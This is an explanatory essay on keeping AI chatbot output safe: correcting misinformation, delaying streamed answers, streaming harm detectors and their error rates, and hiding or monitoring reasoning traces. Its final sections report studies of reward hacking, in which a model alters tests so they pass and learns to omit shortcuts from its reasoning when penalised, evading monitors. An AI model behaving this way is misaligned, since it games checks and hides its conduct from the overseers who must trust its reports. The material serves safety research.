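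*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes a typical experiment in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids started a warehouse fire. They later read that the liquids were not the cause. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids. A correction usually reduces this reliance on the original claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it. Comparing people who read a corrected claim with people who never read it is close to comparing immediate and held release.

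Misinformation seems to have only a small effect, on average, after it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that correction did not entirely remove the effect. The remaining correlation was only 0.05 in size, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay or when people had seen the claim several times. All three factors favour a chatbot that corrects itself within seconds.

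That average deserves some caution. Simmons (2025) argues in *Meaningless Means #4* that averages from such analyses mean very little, partly because the analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Researchers also still disagree about how well corrections work. In December 2025, Chan and Albarracin published a reply to "Corrections are effective for science misinformation", a critique of their own analysis of the subject.

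Some newer experiments on corrections are encouraging. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and participants came to believe it more. The researchers then told them that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, more than it had risen. *Did he or didn’t he?* tested false, negative claims about a person in three experiments. After a retraction, the claims still had a small effect on how participants saw that person in one experiment and no effect in the other two.

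How a service corrects itself also affects whether people keep trusting it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim. A web page, a second "expert" bot or Drew itself then corrected the claim. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself and about 4.8 when the web page or the second bot did.

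These studies mostly tested false claims, often in invented news reports, followed by an explicit correction. A safety filter also withdraws true information, such as Daniel's back surgery, which no correction can make Priya forget. It withdraws threats and slurs too, which make no factual claim to correct. The stock messages from Bing and DeepSeek didn't explain anything, and none of these experiments tested text that silently disappears. A reader who sees a wrong dose vanish may not realise that it was wrong.

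Experiments on juries are a closer parallel to withdrawn text, because jurors may hear evidence that is true but inadmissible. A judge's instruction to disregard such evidence reduces its influence on verdicts but doesn't eliminate it, and the instruction works especially badly when the judge gives no reason.

Retracting a false statement can undo much of its harm if the replacement message explains what was wrong. If the statement reveals a true private fact, retraction is useful only before the user has read it, because afterward it can undo very little of the harm.

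### When holding is worth the wait

A simple test brings these considerations together. Holding an answer until it passes a check is worthwhile when

share of harmful answers × harm of the fragment × part that retraction cannot undo > cost of the delay per answer.

The left side is the average loss from showing text immediately. The first factor should count only harmful answers that the check would catch, because holding text back doesn't stop the ones it misses. False alarms roughly cancel out, since the same check runs whether or not the text is held.

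All the figures in the following table are assumptions, with a user's waiting time valued at $10 an hour, or about 0.28 cents a second.

| | Casual chat | Children's service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harm of the fragment | $5 | $500 |
| Part that retraction cannot undo | 40% | 80% |
| Average loss per answer | 0.02 cents | 20 cents |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 0.07 seconds | 72 seconds |

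The last row is the average loss divided by the cost of one second. For the children's service, holding a 600-token answer for 13 seconds costs 3.6 cents and prevents an average loss of 20 cents, so the service should hold it. For the casual chat, the same delay costs 180 times the loss it prevents.

A medical service might face the same risk as the children's service but could undo more of the harm. If its typical harmful fragment is a wrong dose, a prompt and clear correction might leave only 20% of the harm. The average loss would then be 5 cents, enough to justify a delay of 18 seconds. The service should still hold the answer, but by a much smaller margin. If it withdrew the dose without explanation, more of the harm would remain.

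The harm figure is the hardest to estimate. An average of $500 could mean that every fragment does about $500 of damage, or that one in 10,000 does $5 million and the rest do none. In the second case, an operator could see no harm for a long time and wrongly conclude that the fragments are safe.

The result for casual chat is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes the same price for every second of delay. Holding text in ten-token pieces delays the start by only about 0.22 seconds compared with immediate release. At the assumed price, this costs 0.06 cents, three times what it saves. But users may not mind a delay this short. If they don't, holding small pieces is worthwhile for casual chat too, provided that a check can recognise harm from so little text.

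## Judging partial answers as they are written

Supporters of streaming detectors think a service can mostly avoid choosing between speed and safety. If a detector judges each new piece of an answer within milliseconds, it can stop a harmful answer near its start without noticeably delaying harmless ones. The detector has to recognise harm from a fragment, rarely stop a harmless answer by mistake, and keep up with the model, which has turned out to be the easiest of the three.

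### Why ordinary classifiers struggle with fragments

The obvious approach is to take a classifier that works well on complete answers and run it again after every token. Li and colleagues tried this with four classifiers that they had trained on complete answers. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier catches):

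F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The largest classifier, which had 7 billion parameters, had a macro F1 score of 92.75 out of 100 on complete answers and 78.60 on partial ones. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones. On partial answers, the classifier caught slightly more of the harmful ones but wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7% on complete answers. The other three classifiers lost between 3 and 10 points.

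Repeated checking explains part of the drop. A classifier that runs after every token of a 160-token answer has 160 chances to raise a false alarm, instead of the single chance it would have if it read only the complete answer. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless answers would trigger at least one. The real figure would be lower because each partial answer is almost identical to the one before it, but the risk still grows with the length of the answer.

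The fragments also differ from the classifier's training examples. An answer about locksmiths and an answer about burglary can both begin "The easiest way into a locked flat is". A classifier trained only on finished texts has no basis for treating this opening as ambiguous.

The same mismatch can also make a classifier slow to react. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their detector SentGuard on complete answers only, and another on both complete and partial answers. On WildGuardTest, a public set of test conversations, the first version had caught 54% of the harmful answers by the end of the first sentence, and the second had caught 83%. The average first alarm came around the ninth sentence for the first version, and between the second and third sentences for the second version. Yu and colleagues give no false alarm rates for this comparison, so part of the gain could come from the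 second version raising more alarms on all answers, harmful or not.

### Labelling words and boundaries

To train a detector on partial answers, researchers need to know where in an answer the harm lies. Paying people to label every token would be slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or harmless, then used software to label the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. In "Wait until your neighbours leave and climb through the kitchen window", "neighbours" and "kitchen" would count as harmful, but "until" and "through" would not. They acknowledge that this method misses many nuances.

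Their detector, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), gives each token a score for how much it contributes to harm. During training, an extra component also scores the complete answer. If c is the score for the complete answer and m is the highest score of any single token, the training process tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

1 − c + c × m.

The result is close to 1 if the answer is harmless (c is near 0) or if at least one token has a high score (m is near 1). It is close to 0 only if SCM classifies the whole answer as harmful without giving any token a high score. The token scores therefore come to reflect how the answer ends, even though SCM produces them before the end. This term raises the macro F1 of the version with 1.5 billion parameters from 92.5 to 97.9.

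In use, SCM stops an answer once it has found k harmful tokens. As k increased in the tests, precision rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people. A larger k also lets more harmful tokens through before SCM stops the answer.

SCM achieved a macro F1 above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of an answer's tokens. It caught about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%. In a 600-token answer, 18% is 108 tokens, or about 80 words. If tokens were released immediately, those words would already be on the screen when SCM stopped the answer.

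Li and colleagues tested SCM on answers they had collected and labelled in the same way as its training data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested it on three other datasets, where its F1 for harmful answers averaged 74.5, compared with about 97 on the original data. The best classifier for complete answers averaged only 78.0 on the same three datasets, so much of the drop probably comes from differences in how the datasets define harmful answers.

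*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a detector from Alibaba's Qwen team that looks for the point where an answer first becomes unsafe. To find that point in the training examples, the team cut each harmful answer off after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or "controversial", the token became a candidate. A large model then judged the partial answer without guessing what might follow. The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary, and it and every later token get the same label as the complete answer.

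The partial answer needs to be judged on its own because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening. Otherwise, the boundary could fall on a harmless word.

Qwen3Guard-Stream rates each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and it flags an answer only after two alarms in a row. This filters out isolated errors but delays the flag by one token. To test the timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and in 86.0% of cases the first alarm fell inside that sentence. The timing was less precise when the text included a reasoning trace, which is usually less orderly than an answer.

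### Forecasting harm or waiting for it

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that a detector should estimate where an answer is going. Their detector, StreamGuard, predicts the expected harm of the likely continuations:

V(x, y) = E[H(x, y + z)].

Here x is the user's request, y is the answer so far and z is a possible continuation. H is the score, from 0 to 1, that a safety classifier gives the finished answer, and E means the average over likely continuations.

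Nobody can list every continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the average from 16 samples, four from each of four language models:

V ≈ (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₁₆) / 16.

Suppose an answer begins "The easiest way into your neighbour's flat while he's away is". It contains no instructions yet, but if 14 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the other two score 0, the estimate is 0.875. The researchers sample continuations only when preparing the training data. StreamGuard learns to produce the estimate directly from the partial answer, so it doesn't write 16 continuations while a user waits. By default, it flags an answer after two consecutive tokens score above 0.5.

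Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the Qwen team's 813 unsafe answers. It flagged 92.6% of them on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%.

An alarm counts as "on time" if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, even if it comes on the answer's second word. Because all 813 answers are unsafe, a detector that stopped every answer immediately would get a perfect score. Kavumba and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on harmless answers that share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of these and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better timing doesn't seem to come from stopping more answers overall.

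The way the 16 scores are combined affects both how often StreamGuard is on time and how often it raises false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the highest score instead of the average, it was on time in 95.1% of cases, but false alarms on the harmless answers rose to 6.8%. With the lowest score, false alarms fell to 4.1%, but it was on time in only 82.5% of cases. Results also depend on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard was on time in 93.8% of cases when a small Llama model wrote them all and in 85.9% when a small Qwen model did. It might therefore overestimate the risk for a service whose own model is more cautious than the ones that wrote the continuations, because that model would more often turn a risky opening into a harmless answer.

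Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) disagree with part of this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They consider two answers that share a harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the detector's score for the opening towards 0.5, which they treat as an error because the opening itself is harmless. For StreamGuard, 0.5 would be correct if half of the likely continuations were harmful.

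They disagree about whether a service should stop an answer for what it contains or for what it will probably contain. Forecasting has a clear advantage when the harm takes only a few words, because a detector that waits for those words has already released them. But if the forecasts are accurate, half of the answers that a service stops at a score of 0.5 would have turned out harmless. Readers would see harmless text break off, and the service would have trouble explaining why.

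Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and found that two existing detectors, SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to flag the answers before that token. They conclude that these detectors react to isolated keywords. The detectors could also have been correctly predicting the harm, since these answers did turn harmful. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to run the detectors on harmless answers with the same openings.

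### Judging a sentence at a time

Yu and colleagues think that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgment, so SentGuard waits for a sentence-sized piece and then judges the answer so far. Its training data consists of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For harmful answers, the partial versions cluster around the first unsafe sentence, to concentrate training on the point where the text turns harmful. It can also rate an answer as "uncertain", and each operator decides whether that rating stops the answer or only leads to further monitoring.

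Across five sets of test conversations, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, ranging from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. Its "sentences" average only about ten tokens, so two of them are roughly 15 words.

Detectors differ most on WildGuardTest, where first-sentence detection runs from 18% to 83%:

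| Detector | Caught by sentence 1 | By sentence 2 | By sentence 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 18% | 29% | 48% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 39% | 73% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 34% | 53% | 67% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 64% | 71% | 80% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 65% | 71% | 79% | 11.0% |
| SentGuard | 83% | 89% | 94% | 4.5% |

Yu and colleagues used two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.5, without extra training. General ability evidently doesn't make a model good at this task. GPT-5.5 caught fewer than a quarter of the harmful answers by the first sentence, even though it raised the most false alarms. SentGuard is much smaller, and its advantage probably comes from its training on partial answers.

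Stopping early also saves money, because the model doesn't have to write the rest. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged harmful answers after reading less than 5% of the text, which saved about 450 tokens per answer.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The detectors described so far are separate models that read text, and running a second model costs money. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system of this kind. Its output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold. Together with a classifier for the user's request, it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

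Cunningham and colleagues cut that cost with an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b).

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

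They made two changes to the basic probe. The first was to average its raw scores over 16 tokens during training, and to use a similar running average when the probe is in use, so that a single odd token can't stop an answer. Averaging suits long technical instructions, where evidence of harm accumulates, but it could hide a harm that takes only a few tokens. For example, if scores above zero count as harmful, and 14 tokens have a raw score of −4 while two have a score of +8, the average is −2.5 and the probe doesn't flag the answer.

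They also changed the training penalty to give more weight to mistakes at the positions where the probe's harm score is highest. In a harmful answer, the probe can then rate the harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty, as long as it detects the harm later. In a harmless answer, a single confident false alarm brings a large penalty. This suits a streaming detector, where one alarm is enough to end the answer.

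The finished system uses the probe to screen everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the user's request. The final decision combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. An earlier version used a small language model instead of the probe. It sent only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, but the small model still used about 77% of the total computing power because it had to read everything. With the probe, the system needs 3.5% of the computing power that Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers used.

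Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic has this access for its own models, and so does anyone who runs an open model, but a developer who uses a model through an API doesn't. A probe also works on only one model, while SentGuard or StreamGuard can check text from any source.

Fang and colleagues avoided this restriction by reading the activations of the safety classifier instead of those of the model it protects. Their detector, NExT-Guard, starts from an existing classifier for complete answers. A sparse autoencoder splits the classifier's activations into many separate features, and NExT-Guard monitors about 32 that are more active in unsafe examples. This requires no labels for individual tokens. On three sets of answers, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3, compared with 77.7 for the original classifier. Its lead comes entirely from one set, Safe-RLHF, where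 it scored 88.8 against 63.2, and the original classifier did better on the other two.

### The verdict must arrive before the next token

Even an accurate detector is of limited use if it falls behind the model. Kavumba and colleagues express the speed condition as a ratio:

ρ = r / g,

where r is the time the detector needs for a verdict and g is the time the model needs to write a token. If ρ is below 1, the verdict on a token is ready before the next token appears. If ρ is higher, the number of extra tokens that reach the user is ρ, rounded up, minus 1.

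Kavumba and colleagues found that every StreamGuard model they timed reached a verdict in less time than either of two Llama models took to generate a token. The largest StreamGuard model takes 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. That is 0.97 of the 9.8 milliseconds per token for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and about 0.1 of the 99.2 milliseconds for the one with 70 billion. But at 320 tokens a second, a token takes 3.1 milliseconds, so three more would reach the user before the largest StreamGuard model could stop the answer.

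A detector that judges every token in turn with a ratio above 1 also falls further and further behind. At 50 tokens a second, SentGuard's 36-millisecond checks would give a ratio of 1.8 if it judged every token, and it would have judged only about 55 tokens by the time the model had written 100. Judging ten tokens at a time avoids this.

An ordinary classifier that rereads a partial answer from the beginning every 32 tokens processes about 6,000 tokens over a 600-token answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares rereading with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which processes each token once. Qwen3Guard-Stream's processing time grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length, while the time for rereading grows much faster.

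The speed condition also rules out detectors that reason before they decide. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared two detectors that can check answers about both images and text, one that gives its verdict in one step and one that first writes out its reasoning. The reasoning detector took about 150 times as long and was no more accurate on answers, with an average F1 of 76.6 against 77.3. If a one-step verdict took 36 milliseconds, a verdict with reasoning would take 5.4 seconds, during which a model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce another 270 tokens.

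An alarm can limit only the text that comes after it. The user still sees everything before it, including the words that triggered it. In StreamGuard's timing test, an alarm on the last word of a harmful sentence counts as on time, although the whole sentence is already on the screen. This is why Yu and colleagues combine their detector with a short hold, which delays the start of an answer by about a quarter of a second. For a harm that fits into one sentence, a fast detector makes the necessary delay much shorter but doesn't remove it.

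The surrounding software also has to stop an answer once the classifier flags it, and a better classifier can't make up for a failure to do so. Sharma and colleagues report that when Anthropic invited outsiders to test its classifiers, an implementation error let them receive up to 128 tokens, or nearly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### What deciding early costs in accuracy

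The Qwen team released both a streaming detector and a classifier for complete answers. On six sets of English answers, the classifier with 8 billion parameters averages an F1 of 83.6 and the streaming detector 80.4. The two models were trained separately and have different designs, so the 3.2-point gap doesn't measure the effect of early judgment alone.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a detector stops an answer partway, because it has to judge without the text that would have followed. A history essay may quote a threat before condemning it, or a story may open with a crime that it never describes in usable detail. A check on the finished answer can take the later text into account.

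Better training can recover some of the loss. The largest StreamGuard model judges token by token and averages 81.9 on the same six sets, closing nearly half of the gap. Training on partial answers doesn't seem to make a detector worse at judging complete ones. On complete answers from its five test sets, SentGuard averages 88.7 and the Qwen classifier averages 88.5. This suggests that the remaining loss comes from missing text, not from the training method.

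A service can also run a final check after the streaming detector. The detector stops most harmful answers early, and the final check catches some of those it missed. The service still has to retract these answers, with all the weaknesses of retraction, but there should be far fewer of them.

### False alarms when harm is rare

F1 scores can mislead about how a detector would perform in use, because test sets contain a large share of harmful answers and ordinary traffic contains very few. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful answers. With SentGuard's rates, the service would catch about 90 of them within two sentences but wrongly stop about 7,400 harmless answers, so only about one stop in 83 would be correct.

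This happens even with an excellent detector. On its own test data, the largest version of SCM catches 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly stops only 2.3% of harmless ones. In the traffic just described, it would stop about 2,280 harmless answers to catch 97 harmful ones, and its F1 for harmful answers would fall from 97 to about 8. A detector that catches 90% of harmful answers would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its stops to be correct.

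Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic work in this range. They set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also ran their final system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

| System | Rate | Measured on | Answers stopped per 100,000 |
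|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 7.41% of harmless answers | Five safety test sets | About 7,400, all harmless |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 0.38-point rise in refusals | Traffic on Claude.ai | About 380 |
| Anthropic's calibration target | 0.1% refused | WildChat | About 100 |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | 0.05% refused | Traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50 |

The rates in this table aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's 2025 figures are for classifiers that detect information about chemical weapons, and its 2026 system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary conversations touch on these subjects. SentGuard covers eight categories of harm, so it has many more chances to be wrong. Its test sets also include harmless answers that researchers chose because they look dangerous, so it would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

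Breadth probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Eight narrow classifiers that each refused 0.1% of traffic would together refuse at most 0.8%, about a ninth of SentGuard's rate. But a threat or a privacy violation is harder to define than instructions for a chemical weapon, so classifiers for those harms might not be able to keep refusals to 0.1% without missing much of the harmful content.

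The main benefits of Anthropic's new probe are that it needs much less computation and better resists misuse. It isn't the reason for the low refusal rate, because earlier versions also refused very little real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their version of the previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073%, and the version just before the probe refused 0.036%, slightly less than the final system.

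A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a closer check, as with OpenAI's extra checks on risky requests. In the example of 100,000 answers, a detector with SentGuard's rates would send about 7,500 to a slower classifier. If that classifier wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms (an invented figure), the service would stop 74 harmless answers instead of 7,400. Anthropic's system also uses a closer check, and its probe sends on about a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

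### What the benchmarks leave out

In 91% of the answers in StreamGuard's timing test, the first sentence is already unsafe. The test therefore mostly measures whether a detector can recognise harm that is there from the start. Only about 73 of the 813 answers become unsafe later. StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813, and the published totals don't show how many of those were among the 73. It could therefore have missed anywhere from none to more than half of the answers that become unsafe later.

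The harmful answers in these tests also nearly always follow harmful requests. In the dataset that Li and colleagues built for SCM, 12,677 harmful answers respond to harmful requests and only 160 to harmless ones. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing, so the test set has only about 16 harmful answers to harmless requests. In Kavumba and colleagues' training data, all the unsafe answers came from unsafe requests, so they needed sampled continuations only for those requests.

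SCM, StreamGuard and SentGuard all read the user's request along with the answer. If someone asks how to break into a flat and the answer begins "Sure, here are the steps", a detector can flag it before any step appears. That is useful, but a check on the request alone might have stopped the same answer before the model wrote anything. The high detection rates for first sentences may therefore partly measure how well a detector recognises a bad request that the model has agreed to fulfil.

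Harm that builds up slowly remains the least tested case. One example is the answer that names Daniel near its start and only says much later that "he" is having surgery. The two facts are too far apart for NVIDIA's chunked checks to connect. A streaming detector can connect them because it uses the whole answer so far. But it can't react until the second fact appears, and if that is in the last sentence, it raises the alarm no earlier than a final check would. A better test would include more answers like this and pair each with a harmless answer that is identical up to the last step.

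A detector may get very little warning, as with Priya's office assistant. The progress note was harmless until it reached the words "for back surgery". The Qwen team's safety policy covers the unauthorised disclosure of medical records, so its detector might recognise the problem, but it could hardly do so before the word "surgery". With immediate release, Priya would already have read that word. If the assistant held each sentence until the detector had judged it, she would have seen none of the note, and the wait would have been well under a second.

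## The case for leaving hidden reasoning unfiltered

Priya's office assistant noted in its reasoning trace that Daniel was having back surgery, then left this out of its answer. A developer could try to train the model not to write such things in its reasoning, but many safety researchers advise against this. They want developers to leave the trace as the model writes it, use it as evidence of what the model is about to do, and keep it from users like Priya.

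People who favor leaving hidden reasoning unfiltered object mainly to training against it. A company can delete a sentence from the copy a user sees without changing the model. But if it lowers the model's reward for writing that sentence, it changes what the model writes and may not change what the model does.

### How a penalty can teach concealment

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring program rewards successful attempts, and training makes the text that led to high rewards more likely. The reward usually depends only on the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, says that a reasoning trace that nobody scores can contain things that training penalises in answers, such as an intent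 to misbehave.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem, or it can take a shortcut, such as changing the tests so that they always pass, which researchers call reward hacking. In this invented example, honest attempts pass 60% of the time and the shortcut always passes. The developer then subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the model's reasoning trace mentions the shortcut.

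| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, mentioning the shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward, so training doesn't favour leaving it out. With the penalty, honest work gets a higher reward than a shortcut the model mentions, as the developer intended, but a shortcut it doesn't mention gets a higher reward than either. Once the model has taken a few unmentioned shortcuts by chance, training will make them more common. The developer also loses the easiest way of noticing them.

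Bloggers use the name "The Most Forbidden Technique", from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, for training a model on how it reaches its final output. Long, in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, quotes his rule that a model should be trained only on its final output, and never on its method or on the technique used to inspect that method.

### From o1 to a shared position

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it argued that a hidden trace could let the company "read the mind" of the model and might one day reveal that the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model has to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". The company also didn't want users to see the unaligned text that might result, and therefore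 decided to show them a summary.

The argument applies only if the trace is "faithful and legible". OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the trace. A rival that collects enough questions, traces and answers can train its own model to imitate them, a method known as distillation. DeepSeek showed how well this works by training small open models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. A summary is less useful to a rival because it leaves out many of the steps.

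The commercial motive doesn't refute the safety argument, but the two would lead to different policies. A company could let outside auditors read its traces under a confidentiality agreement if safety were its only concern. If it cared only about its rivals, it would have no reason to avoid penalising what the traces contain.

Anyone can download OpenAI's open models and read their full reasoning, so there is no secret to protect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company still put no direct training pressure on this reasoning, in the hope that developers would use it for monitoring. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can therefore contain invented facts and language that doesn't meet its safety policies, and says developers should not show it to users without filtering, moderating or summarising it first.

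Korbak and colleagues explain more fully why a trace should be informative. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result computed in a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human language.

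On easier tasks, a model doesn't need to write down its reasoning but often does anyway. Korbak and colleagues quote traces containing "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that detects such a sentence can block the action before it happens. This is especially valuable for agents because their actions may be hard to reverse.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how informative a model's reasoning traces are, publish the results, and consider them when choosing which version of the model to release. They think a developer could reasonably train directly on reasoning if this greatly improved the model's behaviour and made its traces only slightly less informative.

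They also make no recommendation on whether users should see the trace. Users who could read it might notice and report problems, but the company would then be under pressure to make the reasoning "look safe" and to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. If Priya read about the surgery in a trace and Daniel complained, the company's quickest fix might be to train the model not to mention medical details in its traces. Later traces would look more discreet, but the company would find it harder to tell whether the model was using those details. This is the main safety reason for hiding a trace instead of cleaning it up.

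### What the vendors show

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw traces of their current commercial models and offer summaries. Google used to display Gemini's detailed reasoning in AI Studio, its site for developers, but replaced it with summaries in 2025. Developers protested in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum with at least 105 comments. One reported that users could still make the model reveal its raw reasoning, so a company can't assume that a hidden trace will stay hidden.

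Hiding a trace is harder when the model needs it again after a tool call. The provider can store the trace or, as with Priya's assistant, have the application keep an encrypted copy. The application then sends the copy back with the tool's result, and the provider decrypts it.

The gpt-oss models have no such protection. They label each piece of text with a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer. The developer's software has to keep the analysis channel off the user's screen and remove the reasoning from past turns before the next turn.

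A company can also show the trace but withhold parts of it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it displayed the model's raw reasoning but encrypted passages that its safety systems flagged. This policy filtered what people saw without requiring any change to how the model reasoned, and the model could still use the encrypted passages. Readers could see from the gap that something was missing, whereas a summary can omit the same passage without any sign.

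### What summaries let through and leave out

A summary is safer than a raw trace only if the summarising model removes what users shouldn't see. OpenAI (2024) tested this for the o1 system card, its safety report on the model. It gave o1-preview a standard set of requests that a model should refuse. In 0.06% of cases, the summary contained disallowed content and the answer did not.

OpenAI's later *o3 and o4 mini system card* gives the summariser a score of 0.95 for keeping its output within the rules, which suggests that about 5% of summaries broke them. This rate is much higher than the earlier one, but it includes summaries whose answers also broke the rules, so the two results don't show that summaries became less safe. Both tests used requests chosen to provoke harmful output, and the rates would be far lower in ordinary traffic.

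OpenAI has also used a general-purpose model, o3-mini, for this job. The *deep research system card* describes how o3-mini was given special instructions to summarise the research agent's reasoning. OpenAI ran its usual tests for disallowed content on o3-mini as well. Those tests could easily miss a case like Priya's, because her request was harmless and the private detail came from a leave record.

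None of these figures measures whether the summaries are accurate. OpenAI trained o1's summariser not to produce disallowed content, so if a trace contains a plan to do something forbidden, the summary may well omit it. The argument against trusting filtered text therefore applies to the summary too. It can help a user follow a calculation, but it is poor evidence of what the model intended.

Defenders of hidden reasoning can reply that the company's own monitor can read the raw trace, so nobody needs to monitor the summary, which is there only to help the user. That works for the company, but users still can't find out whether an odd answer came from an honest mistake or something worse.

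### What happened when training touched the reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) were the first to show that penalising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its thinking. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the work found that models trained under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to do this while still misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues also cite the work as evidence that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour by reading reasoning traces than by watching only what a model does.

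A second case comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training on the reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

In this run, training put direct pressure on the reasoning, and three things changed along the way:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
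- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. The 61% drop therefore seems to reflect a change in the model's wording more than in its behavior. A monitor that searched for telltale words would have shown a large improvement even as the number of shortcuts increased.

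Google also examined a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it likely that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run, although two runs are thin evidence for how large the effect would be elsewhere. The published passage doesn't establish that this pressure caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which can become more common during training anyway.

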